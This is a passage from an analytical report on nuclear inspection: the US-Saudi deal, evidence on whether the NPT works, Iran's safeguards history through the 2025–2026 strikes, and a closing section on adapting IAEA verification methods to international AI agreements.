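| Suspected secret site | Special inspection | Special inspection; consultations if access to a covered site leaves a question open | Complementary access, with special inspection in reserve |

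The terms at the covered sites resemble the Protocol's. Saudi Arabia must describe each building and its use, report relevant imports from the United States and let inspectors take environmental samples. It must give the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle activities. But the Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, concludes from the text that inspectors would have no right of complementary access to undeclared sites elsewhere.

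Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, nevertheless called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). The terms do give his inspectors more than they have now, but the critics have the stronger argument about secret work. Iraq hid its bomb programme outside the places that inspectors could visit, and Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb.

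The agreement could also lead to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia. After a two-year joint study, the two governments could agree to allow enrichment there to 5%, and after another study to as much as 20%. The Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi Arabia could pursue its own programme after ten years if the first study recommended against an American-built plant. That programme would most need the extra safeguards, but they would presumably not apply to it.

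Without a deal, Saudi Arabia might have bought reactors from Russia, China or another supplier and accepted no additional inspection. But Russia and China have so far not sold it enrichment technology, and the United States helped write the suppliers' rule that such sales should require a Protocol or a regional equivalent. Other buyers can now ask Washington for the same exception.

### Did the NPT reduce the number of weapons programmes?

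Governments arguing over the terms of inspection assume that it works. The obvious test, comparing states inside the NPT with states outside it, can mislead badly, although it shows that far fewer members have tried to build bombs.

Suppose that 80 of 100 states never want a bomb and the other 20 are tempted, and that 76 of the first group join the treaty but only 10 of the second. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect, so half the tempted states start a weapons programme whether or not they have joined. There will then be 5 programmes among the 86 members (about 6%) and 5 among the 14 non-members (about 36%). Members will look about six times safer, but only because the tempted states were less likely to join.

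Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Because they could not directly observe how much each government wanted a bomb, they used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make international commitments. They compared the nuclear behaviour of NPT members with that of non-members that had been about as likely to join. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held in a range of tests.

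This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but the correction is imperfect. A government such as India's may readily join treaties on trade, pollution and human rights but stay out of the NPT because it wants a bomb. Its record on other treaties would then make it look more like a typical NPT member than it is.

Jeffrey Kaplow addressed the same question in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), which combines statistical analysis of states' weapons activity with historical research. He also found that membership reduced the likelihood of a weapons programme, after adjusting for which states choose to join. The agreement between the two studies makes a real effect more likely. But both rely on a small number of programmes, many of them secret, and scholars disagree about when some began, so reclassifying a few countries can change the results substantially.

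The inspectors' share of the effect is harder to determine. A state that joins the NPT makes a public promise, accepts safeguards and gets easier access to nuclear trade, all at about the same time. It may also have an alliance that makes a bomb less necessary. In the 1970s the United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on American protection to press them to stop weapons work. Inspectors helped expose suspicious activity, but they could not have applied that pressure themselves.

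Neither study isolates the effect of the Additional Protocol. Too few states have started weapons programmes since 1997 for a useful comparison, and the states with the most to hide have been among the least willing to join. For now, the best evidence comes from individual cases. South Korea's admissions show that the Protocol can expose hidden work, but nobody can count the programmes that governments never started because they feared discovery.

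### A bargain or a cartel?

The usual explanation for why the treaty works, if it does, is the exchange between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman propose another explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), describing the regime as collusion among the most powerful states to keep everyone else from getting the bomb.

During the Cold War, either superpower might have strengthened its side by letting an ally build nuclear weapons. But if both did so, each would face more nuclear-armed opponents and have less control over its allies. Each therefore had a reason to restrain its allies, provided the other did the same. The weaker states went along because the superpowers could reward them for it or punish them for refusing. Inspection helped each superpower check that the other was restraining its allies. This would explain why the Soviet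 Union objected so strongly to letting Euratom inspect West Germany without the IAEA.

The theory fits the way the two governments drafted the NPT together, and it explains the lighter rules for nuclear powers. But it leaves out some of the demand from states without nuclear weapons. Ireland began campaigning for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and Latin American states agreed in 1967 to ban the weapons from their region. These states had their own reasons to want such limits.

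Coe and Vaynman's account is more persuasive as an explanation of enforcement. Most states may want the rules, but only a few can punish a determined violator. If those few fall out with one another, punishment can become unreliable even while members remain loyal to the treaty. The few may also start to compete for customers. The argument that Russia or China will supply Saudi Arabia if the United States refuses resembles the reasoning of a cartel member that cuts its price before its rivals can. One such sale need not destroy the arrangement, but each one makes it harder to ask the next supplier for restraint.

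### When inspection exposes a state to attack

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) considers a different obstacle, the conflict between transparency and security. Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit weapons, yet they rarely do, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict is the main reason. To be sure that a rival is complying, a government must learn a lot about the rival's forces, and the same information may show where those forces are weak and how to destroy them.

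An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can reveal cheating without endangering the inspected country. Suppose a country has agreed to keep no more than 100 missiles, hidden at sites across its territory. Inspectors who visit one site a year will learn too little to rule out another 50 missiles. If they visit every site and record the locations, they can count the missiles, but the country's rival then has a list of targets. If the rival has enough accurate weapons to hit them all, the country would be foolish to let the inspectors in. It may refuse even if it has only 100 missiles and would gladly keep the agreement.

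The authors tested the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. By their estimate, these cases together account for nearly 40% of the world's arms spending over the past two centuries. The American eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's security forces shows that Iraq had good reason to fear exposure. But Iraq had begun to lie and obstruct years earlier, so that danger explains only part of its resistance.

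Ordinary nuclear safeguards mostly avoid exposing military secrets because they concentrate on civilian plants in states without nuclear weapons. An inspector who counts fuel rods at a power station learns little that would help an enemy defeat the country's army. The risk grows when inspectors look for undeclared work at military sites, and these inspections have met some of the strongest resistance to the Protocol. Managed access and environmental sampling can reduce the risk.

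Inspection always carries some security risk, because inspectors cannot check an enrichment plant without knowing where it is, and that location is valuable to an enemy considering an air strike. A government may therefore refuse inspectors it trusts completely if it does not trust the states that will read their reports.

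## 2002 to 2026: Iran, from the closest inspection to almost none

Iran keeps inspectors away from its bombed nuclear plants partly because it distrusts the governments that read the inspectors' reports. Ten years ago it was under the most intensive inspection any country had accepted without first losing a war. Since then the United States has left the agreement that required that inspection, Iran has made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs, and Israel and the United States have attacked Iranian nuclear sites in two wars.

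### The disclosures of 2002

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building Natanz in secret was probably legal, because the rule that then applied to Iran normally required a state to send the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build it.

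But Iran had broken its safeguards agreement in other ways. In 1991 it imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China without reporting it, and later used some of it to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Inspectors asked to take samples there in early 2003, but Iran put them off until August, and by then workers had extensively renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted the tests.

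The particles also misled people for a while into suspecting that Iran had made highly enriched uranium itself. The IAEA later concluded that most of them had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

### Voluntary inspections, 2003 to 2006

Iran's leaders had reason to be nervous in 2003 because the United States had just invaded Iraq. In October they promised Britain, France and Germany that Iran would suspend enrichment and act as if the Additional Protocol were in force. Iran signed the Protocol on 18 December but never ratified it. Inspectors could visit undeclared workshops for a little over two years. In 2005 Iran went further than the Protocol required by twice letting them into parts of Parchin, a military complex. The samples they took there contained no nuclear material.

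The European governments wanted Iran to give up enrichment for good, while Iran wanted them to accept its right to enrich. In August 2005 Iran rejected a European offer and restarted its plant at Isfahan, which turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need.

### The legal argument over the 2005 finding

On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's past breaches amounted to non-compliance. The Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, though it usually tried to decide by consensus. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board put off the report until February 2006.

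Iran's first legal objection was that it had already corrected the breaches by declaring the material and letting inspectors examine it. It also noted that the IAEA's director general had described the breaches to the Board nearly two years earlier without calling them non-compliance, and had said there was no evidence so far connecting them to a weapons programme. It argued that restarting the Isfahan plant, which prompted the vote, was lawful as long as the plant stayed under safeguards. Finally, it pointed to South Korea's hidden experiments, about which the Board had expressed serious concern in November 2004 without finding non-compliance.

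The Board had the better legal argument. A safeguards agreement requires a state to report its nuclear material, and Iran had failed to do so for many years. Under the Statute, admitting a breach later does not cancel it. The Board could have made the same finding in 2003 on much the same facts, but it waited because the Europeans were negotiating. Iran's complaint about unequal treatment was also fair, because South Korea's experiments were much smaller but the Statute does not exempt small breaches.

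After the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It was free to do so because it had never ratified the protocol. The IAEA's staff had feared in the 1990s that states could withdraw access they had granted voluntarily. In December 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed the first of several rounds of sanctions, but Iran continued enriching. In September 2009 it disclosed a second enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow, days before the United States, Britain and France exposed it. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

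### What the 2015 agreement let inspectors do

In July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal limited Iran's nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Iran had to apply the Additional Protocol again and accept checks that no other state faced.

| Term of the JCPOA | How long it was to last |
|---|---|
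| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, with a stock of at most 300 kg | 15 years |
| Daily access to Natanz on request | 15 years |
| Monitoring of the main centrifuge parts as Iran made them | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium concentrate, starting at the mills | 25 years |
| Additional Protocol | Voluntary at first; Iran was to seek ratification within 8 years |

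At Natanz, inspectors installed instruments on the pipes to measure the enrichment of the gas continuously, so they no longer had to rely on samples from their visits. They also used electronic seals that recorded any tampering. Because they tracked uranium from the mill and rotor tubes from the factory, Iran would have needed a secret source of both to run a hidden plant. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in 2017 that his inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in the country.

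The most disputed clause dealt with undeclared sites. If the IAEA suspected secret work somewhere, it first had to give Iran its reasons and ask for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, which started a clock:

- Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on a visit or some other way to settle the question.
- If they failed, a commission of the agreement's eight members (the seven states and the European Union) had 7 days to decide what Iran must do. Five votes were enough.
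- Iran then had 3 days to comply.

Critics said that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site. That is much longer than the 24 hours' notice in the Additional Protocol, but the Protocol sets no deadline for resolving a dispute when a state refuses access. Months of renovation at Kalaye Electric had failed to remove every trace of uranium, which suggests that 24 days would seldom be enough. The critics were more convincing about work that uses no uranium, such as computer modelling of a bomb, because a state could remove all sign of it in an afternoon.

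The negotiators also found a way around the veto, which had divided Baruch and Gromyko in 1946 and kept Iraq under sanctions in the 1990s. If a member of the agreement complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore restore the sanctions but not block them. This "snapback" power was to expire in October 2025.

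Opponents in the United States and Israel objected most to the expiry dates. After 15 years Iran could have built an enrichment plant of any size under ordinary safeguards. Supporters answered that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits that applied to nobody else, and that 15 years was a long time to delay a bomb. Iran's promise in the agreement not to seek nuclear weapons had no expiry date, and neither would the Protocol once ratified.

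### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA and began restoring American sanctions. He objected to the agreement's expiry dates and to Iran's missiles and armed allies, which it did not cover. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The JCPOA was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved as a treaty, so Trump could leave the agreement his predecessor had negotiated.

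Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps. It said the JCPOA allowed it to stop performing its commitments if sanctions returned, and the text did record that position. A series of attacks followed, which Iran blamed on Israel. In November 2020 gunfire killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons research, and parliament responded with a law to reduce inspection. In April 2021, after sabotage at Natanz, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%.

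On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. It could lawfully drop the Protocol, but the Code is part of the arrangements under its safeguards agreement, and the IAEA insists that Iran cannot change those arrangements alone. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Cameras kept recording in some of the workshops, though Iran held the footage, until it removed 27 cameras in June 2022. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. It used a right to refuse individual inspectors, which West Germany and others had wanted in 1971.

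Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and measured the uranium there. But they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had, so they could not tell whether any were missing.

### The finding of June 2025

The Board's second finding of non-compliance concerned older work. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents, which helped lead the IAEA to several undeclared sites. Iran refused access to two of them for about seven months in 2020 before agreeing on 26 August to allow it. Crisis Group records that inspectors then used the Additional Protocol to visit one site and take samples, with a visit to the other to follow. The JCPOA's 24-day procedure might have been quicker, but the American withdrawal had left the Western members with only four of the five votes they needed.

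Inspectors found uranium particles at undeclared sites and asked where the material had come from and where it was now. By June 2024 they still had no satisfactory answer about two of the sites, Turquzabad and Varamin, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). The Board voted 20 to 2 that month to censure Iran. On 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3, it found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material constituted non-compliance, and that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

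Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. That morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States attacked three of them on 22 June. By the time the fighting stopped two days later, the attacks had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

The finding probably made the attack easier to defend in public, but it is unlikely to have caused it. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the vote. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) nevertheless describes the finding as the apparent start of the escalation that led to the strikes, and Iran accuses the IAEA of having prepared the ground for them.

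### The missing uranium

The strikes ended the inspectors' record of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026), a report to its Board, estimates what Iran had when the bombing began. The table covers only the uranium in the form of gas for centrifuges, and Iran had another 834 kg in other forms.

| Enriched to | Uranium | Uranium-235 in it, at most | Significant quantities |
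|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. This fits Rafael Grossi's statement that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the stock, so the total is reliable.

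A bomb would normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is complete at 60%. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed with about 140 kg of uranium-238. At 60% it is mixed with two-thirds of a kilogram, and at 90% with about a tenth. A state that starts with 60% material therefore needs few centrifuges to reach 90%, and they would fit in a small building. Iran denies that it wants a bomb. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, says there is "no credible civilian justification" for the stock.

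Some of the uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the 2025 strikes. The IAEA should check such material every month, but by December 2026 it had not seen any of it for almost 18 months.

### From Cairo to a second war

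The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran for their safety at the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a domestic law could not change Iran's duties under the NPT (UN News, 2025).

On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, it covered all nuclear sites and provided for reports on the bombed sites and the material in them. Iran would follow its new internal procedures before giving access.

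The Cairo arrangement soon ran into the dispute over sanctions. Britain, France and Germany had triggered the snapback in August, less than two months before their power to do so expired, and UN sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China consider the snapback void, arguing among other things that the three European governments had failed to keep their own JCPOA commitments. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about the uranium and the bombed sites, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. Iran formally ended the Cairo arrangement the same day.

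Some inspections continued, however. By late February 2026 the IAEA had visited every undamaged nuclear plant in Iran at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction that contained no nuclear material. Press reports that inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power plant since June 2025 are mistaken. Iran had refused access to all the damaged sites and to the new plant at Isfahan, whose exact location the agency still doesn't know.

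On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the IAEA stopped its inspections once more. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) lists the damage to nuclear sites it could see from satellite pictures:

- At Natanz, attacks damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant.
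- At Khondab, an attack severely damaged the plant that makes heavy water.
- At Bushehr, an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the working reactor.

Nuclear sites outside Iran were also at risk. Grossi told the Board that on 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and that the plant then needed its backup diesel generators (IAEA, 2026). The Emirates accept the Additional Protocol and have given up enrichment.

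Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 to 3 June. Later that month, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They signed it in Islamabad. Grossi said the memorandum put the IAEA in charge of supervising the nuclear terms. Bernama's *IAEA CHIEF SAYS US-IRAN DEAL GRANTS AGENCY ACCESS TO IRANIAN NUCLEAR SITES* (2026) quotes him as saying, "In order to supervise, we need to inspect." Iran would allow visits to its enrichment sites only after a final deal, according to News Channel 5 Nashville's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

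The two sides never reached a final deal. Iran says the United States broke the memorandum within weeks and resumed its attacks. In early September American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Back to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which proposed the resolution, said the Statute had required this step since June 2025. Their statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), counts five earlier meetings at which the Board delayed the referral to give Iran more time.

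Reporting Iran to the UN Security Council led to sanctions in 2006. Doing so again in 2026 was unlikely to lead to anything because Russia and China can veto any new measure, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi urged Iran at a Security Council meeting in October to grant access immediately and called this its legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

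Inspectors went to Bushehr again on 12 to 15 September. It was still the only site they had visited since the war began in February, and probably the one where they could learn least about a bomb, because its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. When the Board met in November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

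Politicians in Tehran, meanwhile, were arguing about leaving the NPT. Lawmakers submitted a bill to parliament's presiding board in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said parliament could pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Iran had not given notice by early December. Threatening to leave gives Iran some leverage, but leaving would forfeit most of it and might invite another attack.

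### Iran's case

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), gives the country's fullest defence in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He told the Board that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to carry them out. He argued that no country can open its plants to inspectors while another is bombing them. He also said it was unreasonable to blame Iran for the gap in inspections that followed, because the IAEA itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety.

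Najafi relied on two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 lets a state suspend a treaty when events make it impossible to perform, and Article 62 when circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Iran never ratified the Convention, but international courts treat these rules as largely binding on all states. The courts also apply the rules strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments when Hungary used them to justify abandoning a dam project with Slovakia.

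Iran's argument that inspection was impossible is strong for periods of bombing and for collapsed buildings. It is weaker for the months between the two wars, when Iran admitted inspectors to undamaged sites. In Cairo, Iran had agreed to procedures that also covered damaged sites, but it gave inspectors no access to those sites and ended the agreement after ten weeks. By early February 2026, it had not accepted the agency's offer of new talks on how to visit them. Iran also passed a law to suspend cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with Najafi's claim that it has suspended nothing.

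He also argued that the Board had no basis for a finding of non-compliance, because the IAEA has never reported that Iran diverted "one gram" of material. The Board had also closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons research in December 2015. But Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement lets the Board act without proof of diversion if the agency cannot verify that there has been none, and the uranium particles at the undeclared sites came to light after 2015. Najafi is right that neither finding proves Iran was building a bomb.

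Iran's fear about how its information will be used is harder to dismiss. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a letter Iran sent to the IAEA in the autumn of 2026. The letter objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, cited President Trump's public threats to attack nuclear sites again, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. Iran has published no clear evidence that inspectors supplied targets. But the Board's resolution of November 2025 asked Grossi to report the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of the uranium, and those reports go to the Board and the Security Council. The United States sits on both, so if Iran declared where its uranium was, it would be telling a government that had bombed the previous storage sites.

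Iran complains of a double standard. IAEA General Conference resolutions describe an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear site as a violation of the UN Charter, and Grossi reminded the Board of them on the day Israel attacked. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Osirak in 1981. In 2025 and 2026 one of the attackers, the United States, had a veto, so a similar resolution was practically impossible.

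### The case for immediate access

The IAEA and the Western governments answer that Iran's duty never lapsed. On 3 February 2026 Grossi wrote to Iran that it could not make its cooperation depend on the removal of perceived threats. If it could, any state with a hostile neighbour could end inspection whenever it liked, and inspection matters most in such states.

The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement by the same four governments, acknowledges that safety concerns have affected inspections, but adds that the agency sees no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away and could return at short notice. This answers the claim that the sites are too badly damaged to enter, but not Iran's fear of another air raid, which one of the four governments could do much to remove.

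The governments have a stronger case on written reports. The safeguards agreement requires Iran to tell the agency without delay what happened to the material at the damaged plants, and writing a report puts no inspector in danger. Iran agreed in Cairo to provide one but never did. The agency offered to discuss how to handle access and take Iran's security concerns into account, and in November it suggested "technical and gradual measures". One such measure could be to let inspectors study the list of locations in Tehran and leave it there, as the 1971 model agreement allows for sensitive plant designs.

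The war explains why inspectors cannot easily go to Fordow, but Iran's lack of cooperation began before the strikes. Iran had refused for six years to explain the uranium particles found at Turquzabad, and it still has not accounted for them. It had also stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in 2021, and was the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have enriched uranium to 60%.

The IAEA and the Western governments have the better legal case. But Iran has a stronger case than they admit about what it can reasonably be expected to do, because full disclosure could endanger it and nobody has offered it credible protection. A ceasefire that held would remove most of that excuse, and Iran's response would show whether the danger was its real reason for withholding information.

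### Did openness protect Iran or expose it?

Iranians who want to leave the NPT can argue that their country let inspectors in for decades and was bombed anyway. The stronger version of this argument is that inspection helped the attackers. Anyone could learn from the IAEA's quarterly reports how much uranium Iran had and how enriched it was, and the agency's inspectors had mapped the plants.

The pattern of the strikes gives this limited support. The IAEA assesses that the attacks of June 2025 affected 8 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities and left 13 unaffected. The remaining one is the new Isfahan plant, which Iran says was also attacked. The attackers seem to have chosen plants that could help make a bomb, whether or not inspectors knew them well. They also had sources of information besides inspections. Exiles revealed Natanz and Western intelligence found Fordow before the IAEA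 had visited either. If Iran is telling the truth about the new Isfahan plant, keeping its location from inspectors did not prevent an attack on it.

There is also some evidence that openness protected Iran. Nobody bombed its nuclear plants while the JCPOA was fully in force, and the bombing came after Iran had reduced inspectors' access. But by then Iran was also enriching uranium to 60%, and in 2024 Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah. Any of these changes could explain the timing. Openness did not stop covert attacks either. Saboteurs struck Natanz in July 2020, when Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol.

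Inspection can reassure an enemy that suspects a secret bomb programme, but it does little to reassure one that objects to what inspectors find. In 2025 Israel objected to Iran having enrichment plants at all, and accurate inspection reports only confirmed that they existed. Menachem Begin had objected to the Osirak reactor in much the same way. Greater secrecy did not protect Iran either. The second war came after inspectors had gone eight months without seeing any of the bombed sites.

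We cannot settle the matter because we don't know what would have happened if Iran had kept giving inspectors full access and kept enrichment low after 2018. Other governments will draw conclusions anyway. Many will notice that nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear plants since it expelled its inspectors, although North Korea is a poor comparison because it has nuclear weapons, an ally in China and artillery within range of Seoul.

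### Libya and Syria

People who think that disarming is dangerous usually cite Libya. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with Britain and the United States. He let inspectors in, and American aircraft flew out centrifuge parts and a bomb design. Sanctions ended and Western leaders visited him. In 2011 he used force against an uprising, NATO bombed his army, and rebels killed him that October. Khamenei had said in March that Gaddafi was wrong to surrender his nuclear equipment.

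A bomb might well have deterred NATO, but Gaddafi was not close to having one in 2003. His engineers had assembled only a few centrifuges and lacked parts for thousands more, so Libya might still have had no bomb in 2011. Giving up the programme also brought him several years of trade and diplomatic recognition. The case is weak evidence about the effects of inspection, because NATO did not need inspectors' reports to find tanks outside Benghazi. But it does show that governments that persuade a state to give up its weapons programme may still help overthrow its leader.

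On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in Syria's eastern desert. The IAEA later judged that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. It then refused them further access. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

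Secrecy did not protect Syria's reactor, which Israel found and destroyed before it started up. But President Bashar al-Assad faced few consequences for refusing inspectors, and he stayed in power for another 17 years. In 2024 his government let inspectors take samples at places that might have been connected with the reactor, and they found uranium particles at one of them. Rebels overthrew him that December, for reasons unrelated to the reactor. The new government wanted sanctions lifted and, like South Africa's when it disclosed its program, no longer had a reason to hide past nuclear work. In June 2025 it promised the IAEA access to the suspected sites.

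### The Review Conference of May 2026

The NPT's members met in New York in the spring of 2026 for their five-yearly review conference. The United States, a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, had just attacked inspected plants in Iran, a non-nuclear-weapon state, for the second time in a year. Iran was hiding the location of enough uranium for ten bombs. The conference ended in May without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. In 2015 the members had failed to agree on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final text, which mentioned the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russian troops had occupied.

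These conferences work by consensus, so one government can prevent agreement, but a failure does not change anyone's duties under the treaty. Inspectors kept working in nearly every other country. But stronger reviews were part of the 1995 bargain, and the members have not agreed on the outcome of a review since 2010. If they keep to the five-year schedule, their next chance to agree will be in 2031.

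## 2023 to 2026: applying nuclear inspection methods to AI

While nuclear inspectors were losing access to Iran, researchers were asking whether similar inspections could work for advanced AI. No international body inspects AI yet. European Union law places extra duties on developers who use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. The United States had a similar reporting rule from October 2023 until January 2025, and Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that all three have relied on companies to report their own figures and that none has an independent way to check them.

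### What an AI inspector would check

Chips train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres for months.

Suppose a treaty forbids using more than 10^26 operations to train one model without approval. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip performs roughly 4×10^14 useful operations a second in training, or about 3.1×10^21 in 90 days. Exceeding the limit in 90 days would therefore take about 32,000 chips. Inspectors would look for groups of chips that large and ask what they had been used for.

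Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this job into parts:

- **Declared work.** Inspectors check that a developer trained its models in the way it reported, and that the results of any required safety tests are genuine.
- **Known data centres.** They check that the chips there did nothing beyond the declared work.
- **Hidden sites.** They check that nobody has a secret data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over many places.

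Checking declared AI work and looking for undeclared work or hidden sites resemble the nuclear inspectors' tests of whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete, respectively.

For a known data centre, inspectors could draw up a balance like the one used for nuclear material, counting chip-hours instead of kilograms. A site with 40,000 chips has 86.4 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and the forbidden run would take about 69 million of them. If the company can prove that it used just over 17 million chip-hours, or 20% of the total, for other work, too few remain for the forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". Several sites can work on one model, so the balance would have to cover all of a developer's sites together.

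Hidden sites are the hardest part of verification, as they are for the IAEA. A state that shows inspectors one data centre cannot prove that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and inspectors could record each one as it left the factory. The 2015 agreement with Iran applied the same idea to centrifuge parts.

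### Krawec's test of the IAEA's tools

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with nuclear practice. It lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for a counterpart to each, both for model development and for chips. It then judges each tool by how complex it would be to build, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing and able to use it, and whether it could start within a year or would take many years. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

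Krawec works through three tools to show the range of results.

| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents, chip shipments and leaks | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more about their compute, their safety incidents and outside audits | Medium | Companies already publish reports on new models, but they can stop |
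| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | It needs an international body with the power to demand it |

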